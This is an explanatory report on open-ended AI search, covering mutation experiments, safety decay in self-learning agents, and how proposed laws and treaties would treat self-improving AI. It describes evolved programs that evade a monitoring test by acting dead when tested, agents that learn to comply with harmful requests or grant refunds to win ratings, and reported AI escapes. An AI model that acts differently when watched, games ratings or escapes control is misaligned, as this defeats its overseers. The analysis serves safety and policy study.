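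The lineages might have survived the harmful mutations without needing them. *On the Beneficial Effects of Deleterious Mutations* (Covert, 2010) tested this by banning harmful mutations. Before each mutant entered the population, Avida ran it on a separate copy of the virtual hardware and compared its fitness with its parent's. If the mutation was harmful, Avida undid it. In other runs, Avida also tried new mutations until it found one that the rules allowed, so that the ban would not simply reduce the number of mutations. Covert ran 50 populations under each version of the ban and 50 without a ban as a control.

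Under every version, the populations ended with significantly lower fitness than the control. Banning only lethal mutations made no significant difference, probably because a program that can't reproduce leaves no descendants. These results match the two kinds of ban in the robot example, where the first prevents later results and the second does no harm.

The published version of the work, *Experiments on the role of deleterious mutations as stepping stones* (2013), reports the same advantage for populations that could pass through harmful mutations. Covert writes on a research center's blog that in 50 populations, each evolving for 45,000 generations, the team found 36 harmful mutations that later combined with another mutation to give a benefit. Only 11 of the 36 proved necessary for further progress, or about one for every 200,000 generations, but evolution stalled without them. Covert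 adds that nobody can predict which harmful mutations will matter, so nobody could have written a ban that exempted those 11.

Covert and colleagues also found that the long-term benefit of harmful mutations shrank or disappeared when they substantially raised or lowered the mutation rate.

These experiments are unusually clear, but "harmful" here means only that a program reproduces more slowly. A safety rule would block results that are dangerous to people, and those may be more or less useful as stepping stones than ordinary failures. The experiments are therefore better evidence against accepting only immediate improvements than against safety rules. Similarly, the Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent had two ancestors that scored worse than their parents.

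### Searches that got around their limits

So far, the bans have worked as intended, but designers of evolving systems often find that their bans fail. Charles Ofria, one of Covert's co-authors, once tried to stop the programs in an experiment from evolving to reproduce faster. The system tested each new mutant in an isolated environment and deleted it if it reproduced faster than its parent. Lehman and colleagues recount that reproduction rates stayed level for a while and then began to rise.

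The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the programs had evolved to stop reproducing when they received those inputs. They looked dead in the test but reproduced quickly outside it. This required no intention to deceive, because the test deleted every fast-reproducing mutant except those that happened to stop during it, and the survivors multiplied.

Ofria then gave the test the same random inputs as the main environment. The programs evolved to perform the tasks that sped up their reproduction only some of the time. A program that performed them half the time had a 50 percent chance of passing the test and could still reproduce faster afterward. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking reproduction rates along each family line and removing any program that reproduced faster than its ancestors.

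In another case, researchers disabled a robot arm's gripper so that it could not open or close, expecting that the arm could then only push a small box around. But MAP-Elites, an algorithm that keeps the best solution it has found for each kind of behavior, found ways to strike the box that forced the gripper to open and close around it. A different team used MAP-Elites to find a six-legged robot's fastest gait for every combination of how often each foot touched the ground. The team assumed the robot could not walk without any foot touching the ground, but the algorithm found a gait in which it flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows.

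Both restrictions blocked one way of achieving the result, using the gripper or the feet, and left other ways open. The search then found methods its designers had not imagined, which is good for creativity but bad for a safety rule that depends on someone listing every dangerous method.

The stories don't show how often this happens, because Lehman and colleagues chose 32 of 90 submissions for being surprising. Ofria also found a lasting fix, but he did so by watching his rules fail in a harmless experiment. With a dangerous system, the first failure might already be serious.

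### Safety that wears off as agents learn

Developers set another kind of limit from the start by training language-model agents to refuse harmful requests. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this training survives when agents learn from their own experience.

In one experiment on memory, a coding agent built on a large Qwen model worked through three rounds of real software problems and summarized what it had learned as strategies for later use, while its weights stayed fixed. The researchers then gave it harmful programming requests, with and without access to those strategies.

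In another experiment, an algorithm revised an agent's workflow, the sequence of steps it follows to handle a task. The algorithm spent 20 rounds trying to improve results on ordinary programming problems. The best version made three independent attempts at each problem and combined them. Nothing in this workflow looked dangerous, but on harmful requests the combining step tended to favor the most detailed attempt, which could also be the most harmful.

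In both experiments, Shao and colleagues also tried adding a short written reminder. They told the agent with a memory to treat its memories as references, not rules, and they included an instruction to consider safety in the combining step.

| Agent's response to harmful requests | Before learning | After learning | With the reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory: refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
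| Memory: carried out | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow: refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow: carried out | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

Agents that made their own tools had a related problem. In 25 test cases, an agent could write a tool for a harmless task and then reuse it on a similar task where a security flaw would matter. Across eight language models, the agents behaved unsafely in an average of 65.5 percent of cases, with a range of 56 to 76 percent.

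The decline can be gradual or sudden. Shao and colleagues tested two models every 10 steps as they trained for 200 steps on problems they had generated themselves, and the models' safety declined gradually. Extra safety training after such training raised one model's share of safe answers only from 59.5 to 62.75 percent, still below its original level. A simulated customer-service agent stayed stable for 50 rounds, then became much less safe by round 60. Between those rounds, it had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and begun to associate refunds with good ratings. Regular testing would probably catch a gradual decline in time, but a sudden one could cause harm between tests.

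Most of these agents were learning to do better on ordinary tasks, not searching for endless novelty. The results therefore show a risk that open-ended agents share with other agents that learn from experience, but not that open-endedness makes it worse. The memory experiment also compared an agent shown a set of coding strategies with one shown none, so part of the effect may come from the extra text rather than what the agent had learned. The models are no longer current, and the reminders were very simple. Still, the experiments show that passing a safety test before learning is a poor guarantee of safety afterward.

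### Steering by choosing what to build on

A designer can also influence an open-ended search without forbidding anything by choosing which results it builds on. The best-known example is the website Picbreeder, where users selected the images they liked from a set and the program produced a new set of variations. The paper *Picbreeder* explains that users could also continue evolving images that other people had published. Stanley reports in *The Picbreeder Experiment* that more than 1,000 users produced almost 10,000 images in seven years.

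Kenneth Stanley, one of Picbreeder's creators, was evolving variations on an alien face when he noticed that the eyes had moved down and looked like the wheels of a car. A few selections later, he had a picture of a car. The experience gave him the idea for novelty search. Aiming for the car from the start would probably have failed. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) notes that evolution toward a single target fails to reproduce Picbreeder's images even when researchers give it the finished image. Ordinary neural-network training can reproduce them well, but only if people fix the network's layout in advance.

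Picbreeder shows that people can make a search productive through their selections alone. Each person steered it toward whatever they liked, with no shared goal. But people are slow, and a system that produces thousands of results a day would need far more attention than they can give.

Earle and colleagues tested whether AI could take over by rebuilding Picbreeder with vision-language models, which process both images and text. In each session, a model chose an image to start from, selected favorites for 20 generations and published one result. Each run had 2,000 sessions, and the team did six runs per condition. They scored each collection on how well it covered 1,824 common objects, such as animals and tools, and on how visually varied it was. Higher is better for both:

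| Who selected the images | Recognizable objects | Visual variety |
|---|---|---|
| People, on the original site | 0.089 | 0.681 |
| Models | 0.087 | 0.614 |
| Models, with a quarter of selections random | 0.088 | 0.638 |
| Models with 1,000 different personalities | 0.088 | 0.665 |
| Random choice throughout | 0.080 | 0.612 |

The models were nearly as good as people at finding recognizable objects, but their collections were hardly more varied than random ones. They kept returning to the same images and often published dozens of versions of one shape. People made larger leaps, for example from a face to an eye to a frog to a car. Some randomness helped the models, but too much made the images less recognizable.

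Assigning the models a thousand different personalities brought the variety of their images closest to people's. But 10 to 20 percent of the images in those collections were noisy patterns, meaningless to people. Earle and colleagues suspect that these had evolved to exploit quirks in how the models process images.

### Models of interestingness

*OMNI* and *OMNI-EPIC* use language models to choose training tasks, rather than pictures. They try to avoid tasks that are new and learnable but pointless. For example, a walker that can cross a 50-centimeter gap could practice on gaps of 51, 52 and 53 centimeters without learning anything that matters. People easily recognize such tasks but find it very hard to write a formula that identifies them. *OMNI* (2023) therefore uses a language model to pick the interesting tasks from those an agent could learn.

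*OMNI-EPIC* (2024), which Clune co-wrote, extends the idea to a system that writes the code for its own tasks and training environments. The system generates each new task from a small group of related tasks in its archive. A language model then judges whether the new task is interestingly different from the most similar ones in the archive. This separate check is useful because the archive is too long for the model to read at once, and judging a task is often easier than inventing a good one. The paper compares this with a scientist who has an idea and then checks the literature before publishing.

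Both systems steer toward what a model estimates people would find interesting, whereas Picbreeder's users chose what interested them. The Picbreeder replication suggests a weakness in replacing users with a model, since a model's choices may be less varied than those of a thousand different people. But the models in that experiment chose among abstract pictures, and they may be better at judging tasks described in text.

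Steering a search toward interesting tasks does not make it safe. *OMNI-EPIC* lists novel, surprising, diverse and worthwhile as examples of what makes a task interesting. A new way to break into computers would be novel and surprising. A model might reject it as not worthwhile, depending on how it interpreted that word.

The designer could ask the model to judge safety separately. This would probably help, but the effect may be small. In Shao and colleagues' workflow experiment, the combining step was also a language model choosing among candidates, and an instruction to consider safety reduced the share of harmful requests it carried out by only 5.6 percentage points. If images can evolve to exploit a model's judgment of what is interesting, other results could also evolve over a long search to exploit its judgment of what is safe, much as Ofria's programs exploited his test.

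### Where to put the limit

Designers can limit what a search may try, what it may build on, or what may leave the sandbox, the closed environment where it runs. In the robot example, a designer worried about diving could ban it entirely, let the robot dive in a trial but stop the search from building on the skill, or allow diving in simulation but never install the skill on a real robot.

| Limit on | Cost in novelty | Main weakness |
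|---|---|---|
| The space searched | The forbidden results and everything reachable only through them | Someone must describe the danger in advance |
| The selection step | The same later results if the limit is strict; mostly delay if it is only a preference | The dangerous result still exists, and the judge may be wrong |
| What leaves the sandbox | Little inside the sandbox; outside it, only what reviewers reject | The sandbox may leak, and the tests may miss something |

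Sheth and colleagues suggest methods of each kind. To limit the space searched, they propose keeping exploration within a set distance, ε, so that it can't go too far into unknown territory. The drawback depends on where the designer measures the distance from. If it is always measured from the same set of approved results, the search will eventually run out of new things to find. If each newly approved result becomes a starting point, the search can go much further in small steps, but it can't make the large leaps that Picbreeder's users made. It could also drift a long way from anything people originally considered safe.

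They also propose a complexity budget, which would limit how complicated new results can be and would change with circumstances. This reduces novelty when the system could move faster than its observers, though results that people can't follow are of limited use to them. For the selection step, they suggest letting human overseers filter the results that the system carries into later rounds. A strict filter would have stopped the 11 necessary mutations in Covert's experiment, but one that only favored safer results might have let some of them through.

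Limiting what leaves the sandbox reduces novelty the least, because the search can still pass through a dangerous result on its way to a safe one. It is probably the best choice for a simulated robot, because its headfirst dives hurt nobody. It is much less attractive when the dangerous result is information, because a person who reads it can't unlearn it, or when the system itself might get out, as OpenAI's agents did. The sandbox can still reduce novelty if the system needs the outside world to make progress. An agent that learns from the internet or laboratory experiments would have much less to discover in a closed simulation.

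It therefore seems sensible to restrict the search itself only where an attempt alone could do serious harm, and to rely on exit controls where a reliable sandbox is available.

### Whether anyone has measured the trade-off

No experiment yet seems to have gradually tightened a safety limit on an open-ended search and measured both the harm prevented and the novelty lost. Covert and colleagues came closest to measuring the loss, but they measured it in fitness, and their ban had nothing to do with safety. Shao and colleagues measured how much safety agents lost, but not how much new ability they would have to give up to keep it. Earle and colleagues compared variety with recognizability. Sheth and colleagues argue that safety, speed and novelty form an "impossible triangle", but give no measurements.

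A direct measurement would need two numbers for each limit:

harm prevented = 1 − H′/H

novelty lost = 1 − N′/N

Here H and N are the numbers of harmful and worthwhile new results without the limit, and H′ and N′ are the numbers with it. Suppose a search produces 100 harmful results and 1,000 worthwhile ones, and a limit reduces these to 10 and 950. The limit prevents 90 percent of the harmful results and loses 5 percent of the worthwhile ones, which most people would accept. If the worthwhile results fell to 200 instead, the search would lose 80 percent of them for the same reduction in harm.

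In 2020, Ecoffet and colleagues proposed a benchmark that could supply such numbers. Researchers would give an algorithm that evolves images to fit many categories at once a list of wanted categories and a list of forbidden ones. The algorithm would have to produce convincing images for the wanted categories without ever producing one for a forbidden category. The researchers could lengthen the forbidden list to see how quickly the wanted images became harder to reach. They could also repeat the test with each of the three kinds of limit, using the same computing budget.

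Such a test would be safe to run, because the results it treated as harmful would be harmless pictures. But it would have a clear weakness as a guide to more powerful systems, because the researchers would know every forbidden category in advance. The designer of an open-ended AI would also have to guard against harmful results that nobody had anticipated.

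## Which open-ended research the proposed restrictions would permit

The designer of an open-ended search can't list every harmful result in advance, and neither can a legislator. Most restriction proposals therefore regulate activities, such as self-improvement or training with more than a certain amount of computation. Five cases show how much open-ended research these rules would stop:

- A university group runs POET, which generates obstacle courses and trains walkers on them, on ordinary processors.
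- An AI company has a language model write millions of practice tasks for its next leading model.
- Researchers keep an archive of coding agents that rewrite their own programs in a sandbox, like the Darwin Gödel Machine. The weights of the underlying model stay fixed.
- A company automates AI research from the idea to the validated result, as Recursive intends.
- A company releases an agent that keeps setting itself goals and learning from the results.

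| Case | Beijing red lines | *A Narrow Path* | Khanna's bill | Sanders–Casar bill | MIRI's draft treaty | Aguirre's caps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| POET in a small simulator | Unclear | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
| Tasks for a frontier model | Permitted with approval | Prohibited | Unclear | Prohibited during the pause, then permitted with approval | Prohibited | Permitted up to the caps |
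| Self-rewriting coding agents | Unclear | Prohibited | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Permitted |
| Automated AI research | Prohibited | Prohibited | Prohibited until an agency approves | Unclear | Prohibited | Permitted up to the caps |
| Released agent that keeps learning | Prohibited | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Permitted until its training reaches 10²² operations | Permitted up to the caps |

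A third of the verdicts are unclear, and most of those concern the coding agents and the released agent.

### POET and the frontier model

POET is the clearest case of open-ended research that the restrictions would permit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) defines a training run as any process that optimizes an AI's parameters, including curriculum training. POET's runs therefore count, but they use very little compute. Enhanced POET used 750 processor cores for 12 days. Even if each core performed 100 billion operations per second, a generous assumption, the total would be about 8 × 10¹⁹ operations, less than a hundredth of the 10²² at which the treaty's monitoring begins.

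The Beijing red line has no minimum size, and it also covers AI systems that create new ones of similar or greater ability. POET copies two-legged walkers and produces better ones throughout its run, without human approval. The scientists who signed the statement were surely not thinking of such walkers, but a law that copied their sentence would leave a court to decide whether POET was banned.

It is also unclear whether *A Narrow Path* would permit Enhanced POET, because the proposal would stop AI systems found by optimization from improving other AIs. Enhanced POET uses evolved neural networks to generate the landscapes its walkers learn to cross, so one could argue that those networks are improving the walkers.

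The treaty is more likely to restrict research on POET's successors than the running of POET itself. It restricts research that would materially advance AI toward superintelligence, and its commentary mentions "fast genetic algorithms" among the approaches it might have to cover later. A regulator convinced by Clune's case for AI-GAs would have a good reason to restrict research on them.

The treaty's computing limits would rule out open-ended research that involves training a frontier model. Training DeepSeek-R1, which was close to the frontier in 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, four times the limit for a training run.

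Smaller projects, between 10²² operations and those limits, need approval before training starts. The coalition enforcing the treaty must receive all the training code and data, and inspectors from both the United States and China must then be physically present and approve the run in writing. But an open-ended run that invents its tasks as it goes has no complete dataset to hand over in advance. The inspectors could approve the run if they accept the code that generates the tasks as sufficient. If they insist on seeing the tasks themselves, the rule would prohibit open-ended training at a scale where it allows training on fixed data.

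These runs must also use only techniques on an approved list. A task generator could be on that list, but a learning rule that the system invented during the run could not. The treaty therefore permits more research on systems that choose their own tasks than on systems that change how they learn.

Regulators would also have to decide what computation to count. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) notes disagreement over whether limits should cover only a model's initial training or also its later training and use. Running the generator to write tasks doesn't change any weights, so under a limit that counts only training, a company could use as much computation as it liked for this.

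What the other proposals would permit depends more on who is involved. Engineers who set up the generator and run the training arguably give both the approval and the assistance that the Beijing statement requires. *A Narrow Path* might allow AI-written tasks if a person decided which ones to use, but nobody can do that for millions of tasks. Khanna's bill would require a license to train any frontier model, and its ban on recursive self-improvement might also apply if each model wrote the tasks for the next.

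### Agents that rewrite their own code

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* counts changes to an AI system's own code as recursive self-improvement if they make the system meaningfully more capable and the improved version then makes more such changes. The Darwin Gödel Machine fits this description well.

Khanna's bill might not cover the Darwin Gödel Machine. According to Stan (2026), in *Ro Khanna plans a bill to ban self-improving AI, CNBC reports*, the bill would ban *models* that recursively self-improve. The Darwin Gödel Machine changes only the program around its model. But an agency could reasonably decide that the ban applies to the agent as a whole. The agency would also set standards for sandboxes, kill switches and physical isolation from networks, so it could approve such experiments under strict conditions.

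The treaty has the same gap, because the search for better agents changes no weights and so is not a training run, however much computing power it uses. The treaty's article on research restricts work on better methods for *training* general-purpose AI, so it also seems not to cover the coding agents. But the commentary says the ban would need to cover progress in the algorithms used when a trained model runs, which could include the coding agents.

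Scher and colleagues focused on training partly because, as of August 2025, existing AI systems did not obviously seem able to substantially speed up the creation of superintelligence just by running. METR's estimate that AI accounts for most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic makes that much less safe to assume. Scher and colleagues anticipated this problem, writing that once AI can substantially automate its own development, controls would have to cover its use as well as its training.

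Whether the Sanders–Casar bill would permit open-ended research with self-modifying agents depends on whether it bans systems that can modify their own functions or treats that ability only as a warning sign. Roll Call reports that the bill's "precursor characteristics" also include helping to design weapons of mass destruction and deceiving people. An agent that rewrites its file-viewing tool modifies its own functions, but this is far less dangerous than helping to build a nuclear weapon.

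The wording of a restriction affects which research it would permit, as two descriptions of legislation in California show. KTVU describes a moratorium on "self-improving" AI, which would probably cover the coding agents. Senator Josh Becker's *Senator Becker introduces first-of-its-kind AI pacing legislation to protect consumers* refers to safeguards against "rapidly escalating AI capabilities". An agent that improves on one programming benchmark over two weeks might not fit that description.

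### Automated research and agents that keep learning

Recursive's published experiments would easily stay within the computing limits. In one experiment, each attempt trains a small language model for five minutes on one chip. If the chip performs 10¹⁵ operations per second, an attempt takes at most 3 × 10¹⁷ operations. Under the treaty, a large search over training settings counts as a training run, but reaching the monitoring threshold would take more than 33,000 attempts.

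The treaty's research ban is a much bigger obstacle. It restricts work that would significantly increase the abilities of general-purpose AI or dramatically reduce the computation needed to build it. One of Recursive's results cut a training time by less than 3 percent, which isn't dramatic. But the company says it aims to build superintelligence, which the treaty is meant to prevent.

The Beijing statement would also rule out Recursive's full plan. People could approve the process, but they would not be assisting if AI had the ideas, carried them out and checked the results. The statement might permit a version in which researchers kept doing some of the work.

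A released agent that keeps learning has this problem too, since no person assists with each improvement. *A Narrow Path* would ban AIs from improving *other* AIs. The ban is probably meant to cover an agent that improves only itself, but the wording is ambiguous.

Under Khanna's bill, it is unclear what counts as changing a "core objective". Suppose a company tells an agent to keep a warehouse's robots working, and the agent decides to learn how to replace a worn wheel. That looks like an intermediate goal, so the core objective hasn't changed. A vaguer instruction would leave much more room to dispute whether the core objective had changed.

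The approval that the Sanders–Casar bill requires before public deployment would go out of date as the agent learned.

Whether the treaty would restrict an agent depends on how the agent learns. Saving notes and programs, as the Minecraft agent Voyager does, doesn't count as training. An agent that updated its weights nonstop on one chip performing 10¹⁵ operations per second would reach the monitoring threshold after about 116 days and the limit on further training after a little over three years, assuming regulators add up all the updates. If they counted each night's learning as a separate run, the agent might never reach either limit.

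### What one approval covers

If a proposal allows research with approval, its effect depends on whether the operator or regulator approves each item the system produces, the generator that produces the items, the whole training run, or only the release of the finished system.

AdA, DeepMind's agent in a world of colored objects, shows the difference. Its training collection contained 25 billion task variants. If a reviewer spent one second on each and never slept, the work would take:

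25,000,000,000 seconds ÷ 31,557,600 seconds per year ≈ 790 years

More reviewers would help, but not enough. To keep up with a run, the number of people reviewing at any moment must be at least:

reviewers = N × t / T

Here N is the number of items, t is the time to review one, and T is the length of the run. AdA trained for about five weeks, so reviewing the whole collection in that time would take nearly 8,300 people working around the clock. Reviewers could skip variants the agent never encountered, but the curriculum chose tasks as the agent improved, so they would have to review each choice while training paused. Requiring approval for each item would in practice end this kind of research.

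The proposed restrictions would still permit some open-ended research. The Darwin Gödel Machine produced its results in 80 rounds over about two weeks. If a programmer spent an hour on the change from each round, the work would take 80 hours, which is about full time for the length of the run. These changes also deserve more attention than an arrangement of colored blocks, because they affect how the agent makes later changes.

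AdA's reviewers could also approve components. At one second each, a reviewer could inspect all 50,000 landscapes and 500,000 games in 153 hours, or about four weeks of full-time work. Approving components is safe only if harmless ones can't combine into something harmful, which is a reasonable assumption for spheres and cubes but a poor one for chemicals or software.

Approving the generator takes a single decision, though making it responsibly would take time. Approving the whole run covers more, including the learning algorithm, the computing budget and the sandbox. MIRI's treaty mostly regulates at this level. Requiring approval only for release would interfere least with research but leave work in the laboratory unsupervised.

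### Whether approving a generator gives enough control

People who want human approval of self-improvement could fairly object that approving a generator means approving billions of things nobody has looked at. Reviewers could inspect a random sample. If they check n items and find nothing harmful, they can be about 95 percent confident that the harmful share is below:

3 / n

Sampling can show that a generator is usually harmless, but it can't rule out rare dangers. One reviewer spending a second on each task could check 28,800 tasks in an eight-hour day. If all were harmless, the harmful share would probably be below about 0.01 percent, which could still be 2.5 million tasks out of 25 billion.

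A random sample of the collection may also miss the tasks that matter most. A curriculum selected AdA's training tasks, so a task that is rare in the collection could appear much more often in training. Reviewers should therefore sample from the tasks the agent trains on, and keep doing so as the curriculum changes.

Limiting what the generator can produce would be more reliable. With the original POET, an engineer could examine the most extreme courses and be fairly sure about the rest. An engineer could not be as sure about a system like OMNI-EPIC, which writes its own environments as code, unless a sandbox limited what the code could do. The closer a generator comes to Clune's ideal of being able to express any environment, the less anyone approving it can know about what it will produce.

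Even 790 years of inspection would not reveal everything harmful an agent could learn, because tasks that are harmless individually can teach it something harmful together. For example, a thousand ordinary exercises in finding software bugs could produce a very capable hacker. Approving each task therefore takes too long and is still insufficient, so someone has to test the agent itself as it learns.

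The treaty would let the coalition's technical body request copies of the model during a monitored run and pause the run if it saw worrying abilities or behavior. Approving a generator could give people real control if they combined it with tests during the run and firm limits on what the generator can do, but approval alone would do little more than let the run start.

### Laws that already approve changes in advance

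Regulators already approve some changes to AI products before the changes exist. Since 2022, US law has allowed the maker of a medical device to include a "predetermined change control plan" in its application to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In its guidance, the FDA asks for a description of the planned changes, a method for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. If a later change follows the authorized plan, the company doesn't need to apply again.

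Suppose a program looks for tumors in scans from two types of scanner. The plan might allow the company to retrain it on images from a third type, as long as it still found at least 95 percent of the tumors in a fixed test. The FDA would approve the purpose of the change and the test in advance, but would not inspect the new weights before each update.

The European Union's AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk systems that keep learning after they reach the market. A substantial modification normally requires a new assessment, but changes that the provider determined in advance and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial.

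These laws show that requiring human approval need not mean requiring it for every change. Similarly, under MIRI's treaty, a technical body would approve a set of small modifications to a training run in advance, and the developer would report each one when making it. A comparable plan for an open-ended system could define the range of tasks, require regular tests and specify which results would stop the run.

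The comparison with the tumor detector fails for open-ended systems, which are useful because they produce things their designers did not foresee and so could not describe in the application. The detector's maker knows what it wants to change and what a good result looks like. The detector also has one intended use, so the FDA knows what to test, whereas a general agent that learns new skills may need tests for abilities that nobody knew it would acquire.

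Both laws also deal with products. The AI Act generally exempts research and development before a system reaches the market, so Recursive would be free to let a system improve itself in the laboratory, which is what supporters of a ban most want to prevent.

A plan could still approve an experiment's boundaries without describing its results. Operators can know in advance that a system has no internet connection, a limited computing budget and no access to its own tests, even if they can't predict what it will invent. This works best for research that can succeed inside such boundaries, and the boundaries have to hold. Senator Bernie Sanders points to cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta acknowledged that their AI had escaped human control and broken into other companies' systems.

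### Research too small to find

Rules restricting small AI experiments would be of limited use because such experiments are easy to hide. Scher and colleagues think inspectors could easily find a data center with 100,000 advanced chips and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and think fewer than 100 could be quite difficult to find.

The treaty would let people keep up to 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or their equivalent, without monitoring. In 2025, 16 H100s cost about $500,000. Scher and colleagues calculate that, at realistic efficiency, these chips would take 7.3 days to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. They consider two years impractical enough to discourage cheating.

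The lower limit on further training is easier to break. At the same speed, 16 chips would reach 10²³ operations in 73 days. A group with half a million dollars could download an existing model and use unmonitored hardware to give it more open-ended training than the treaty allows.

A group that only rewrites the program around a model may not need its own chips. A company can look for suspicious requests if the group rents its model over the internet, but not if the group downloads a model.

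The treaty provides for monitoring people as well as chips, through interviews with researchers, auditors inside selected organizations and protection for whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues estimate that leading AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, few enough that many of them could feasibly be tracked. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions more know the basics. The treaty's drafters accept that a project on an alternative kind of AI might need only a few researchers and ordinary hardware.

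One reply is that regulators can ignore small projects because only large runs are dangerous. The evidence on open-ended systems mostly supports this, since progress slowed in both POET and AdA within their narrow worlds. Regulators who searched for small projects would also have less time to oversee the companies with the most powerful models.

The difficulty is that a method discovered in a small experiment may work in a large one. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued, abilities that require 10²⁴ operations today would require only 10²² in a little over four years:

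3^4.2 ≈ 100

Runs that the treaty now prohibits would then fit below its monitoring threshold. Individual discoveries can also bring sudden gains. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, reduced the computation needed by an estimated factor of 7.2. Such gains are the main reason the treaty restricts research as well as training.

The risks of open-ended research don't justify banning every small experiment. In most cases, a discovery becomes dangerous only when someone applies it to a powerful model, and regulators are much more likely to notice that than to find a few researchers with a new idea. The exemption for small runs would need regular review, however, because the amount of computation that counts as small will keep falling.

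### Wording that would separate the cases

The phrase "self-improving AI" covers too much if it includes POET and too little if it leaves out agents whose weights stay fixed. A better rule would depend on what the AI changes, how powerful the changed system is, and whether that system carries the process on. It might read:

> No one may, without prior approval, run a process in which AI repeatedly changes an AI system's weights, code, goals or training tasks and the changed system continues to the next round. This rule applies only to systems that rely on a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. One approval may cover a generator or an entire run if it specifies what may change, where the system may operate, how often independent evaluators will test it, and which results will stop the process. The AI may not change these conditions. Public release requires separate approval, and any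 learning after release must stay within that approval's limits.

The 10²⁵ figure comes from the Sanders–Casar bill. *International Agreements on AI Safety* describes such thresholds as an "initial filter". They would serve the same purpose here, and the conditions on changes and testing would do the rest of the filtering.

POET would need no approval. A company that generated tasks for a frontier model would need one approval for the run, not one for each task. The coding agents would need approval if they used a model above the threshold, even though they never changed its weights. A group that used a smaller model could work without approval.

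Recursive could continue experiments in which AI improves small models. It would need approval once its system started to improve the large model or the agents doing the research. The released agent could choose intermediate goals and keep learning within approved limits, but it could not change its ultimate aim or avoid further tests.

Supporters of a ban would give up a great deal under this rule, which would allow recursive self-improvement, even of powerful systems, whenever a regulator was satisfied with the safeguards. It would also allow small-scale research that could discover methods that make larger systems more dangerous. Companies might try to avoid the rule by having an employee approve each change without reading it, so regulators would have to treat such a process as automatic.

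The rule also depends on regulators knowing which test results should stop a run. The Institute for Security and Technology reports no consensus yet on which signals should trigger closer monitoring or a pause. Until there is one, regulators would have to either set cautious limits that stop some harmless runs or refuse to approve the most powerful systems.

Open-endedness researchers would work more slowly and with less freedom. They could not let a powerful system redesign its own tests, and they would have to describe its boundaries before knowing where the search might lead. If the search found a promising direction outside those boundaries, they would have to stop and apply again. Large companies could probably handle the delay and afford the outside evaluators more easily than a university group could, so the rule might leave research on the most powerful open-ended systems to a few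 firms.
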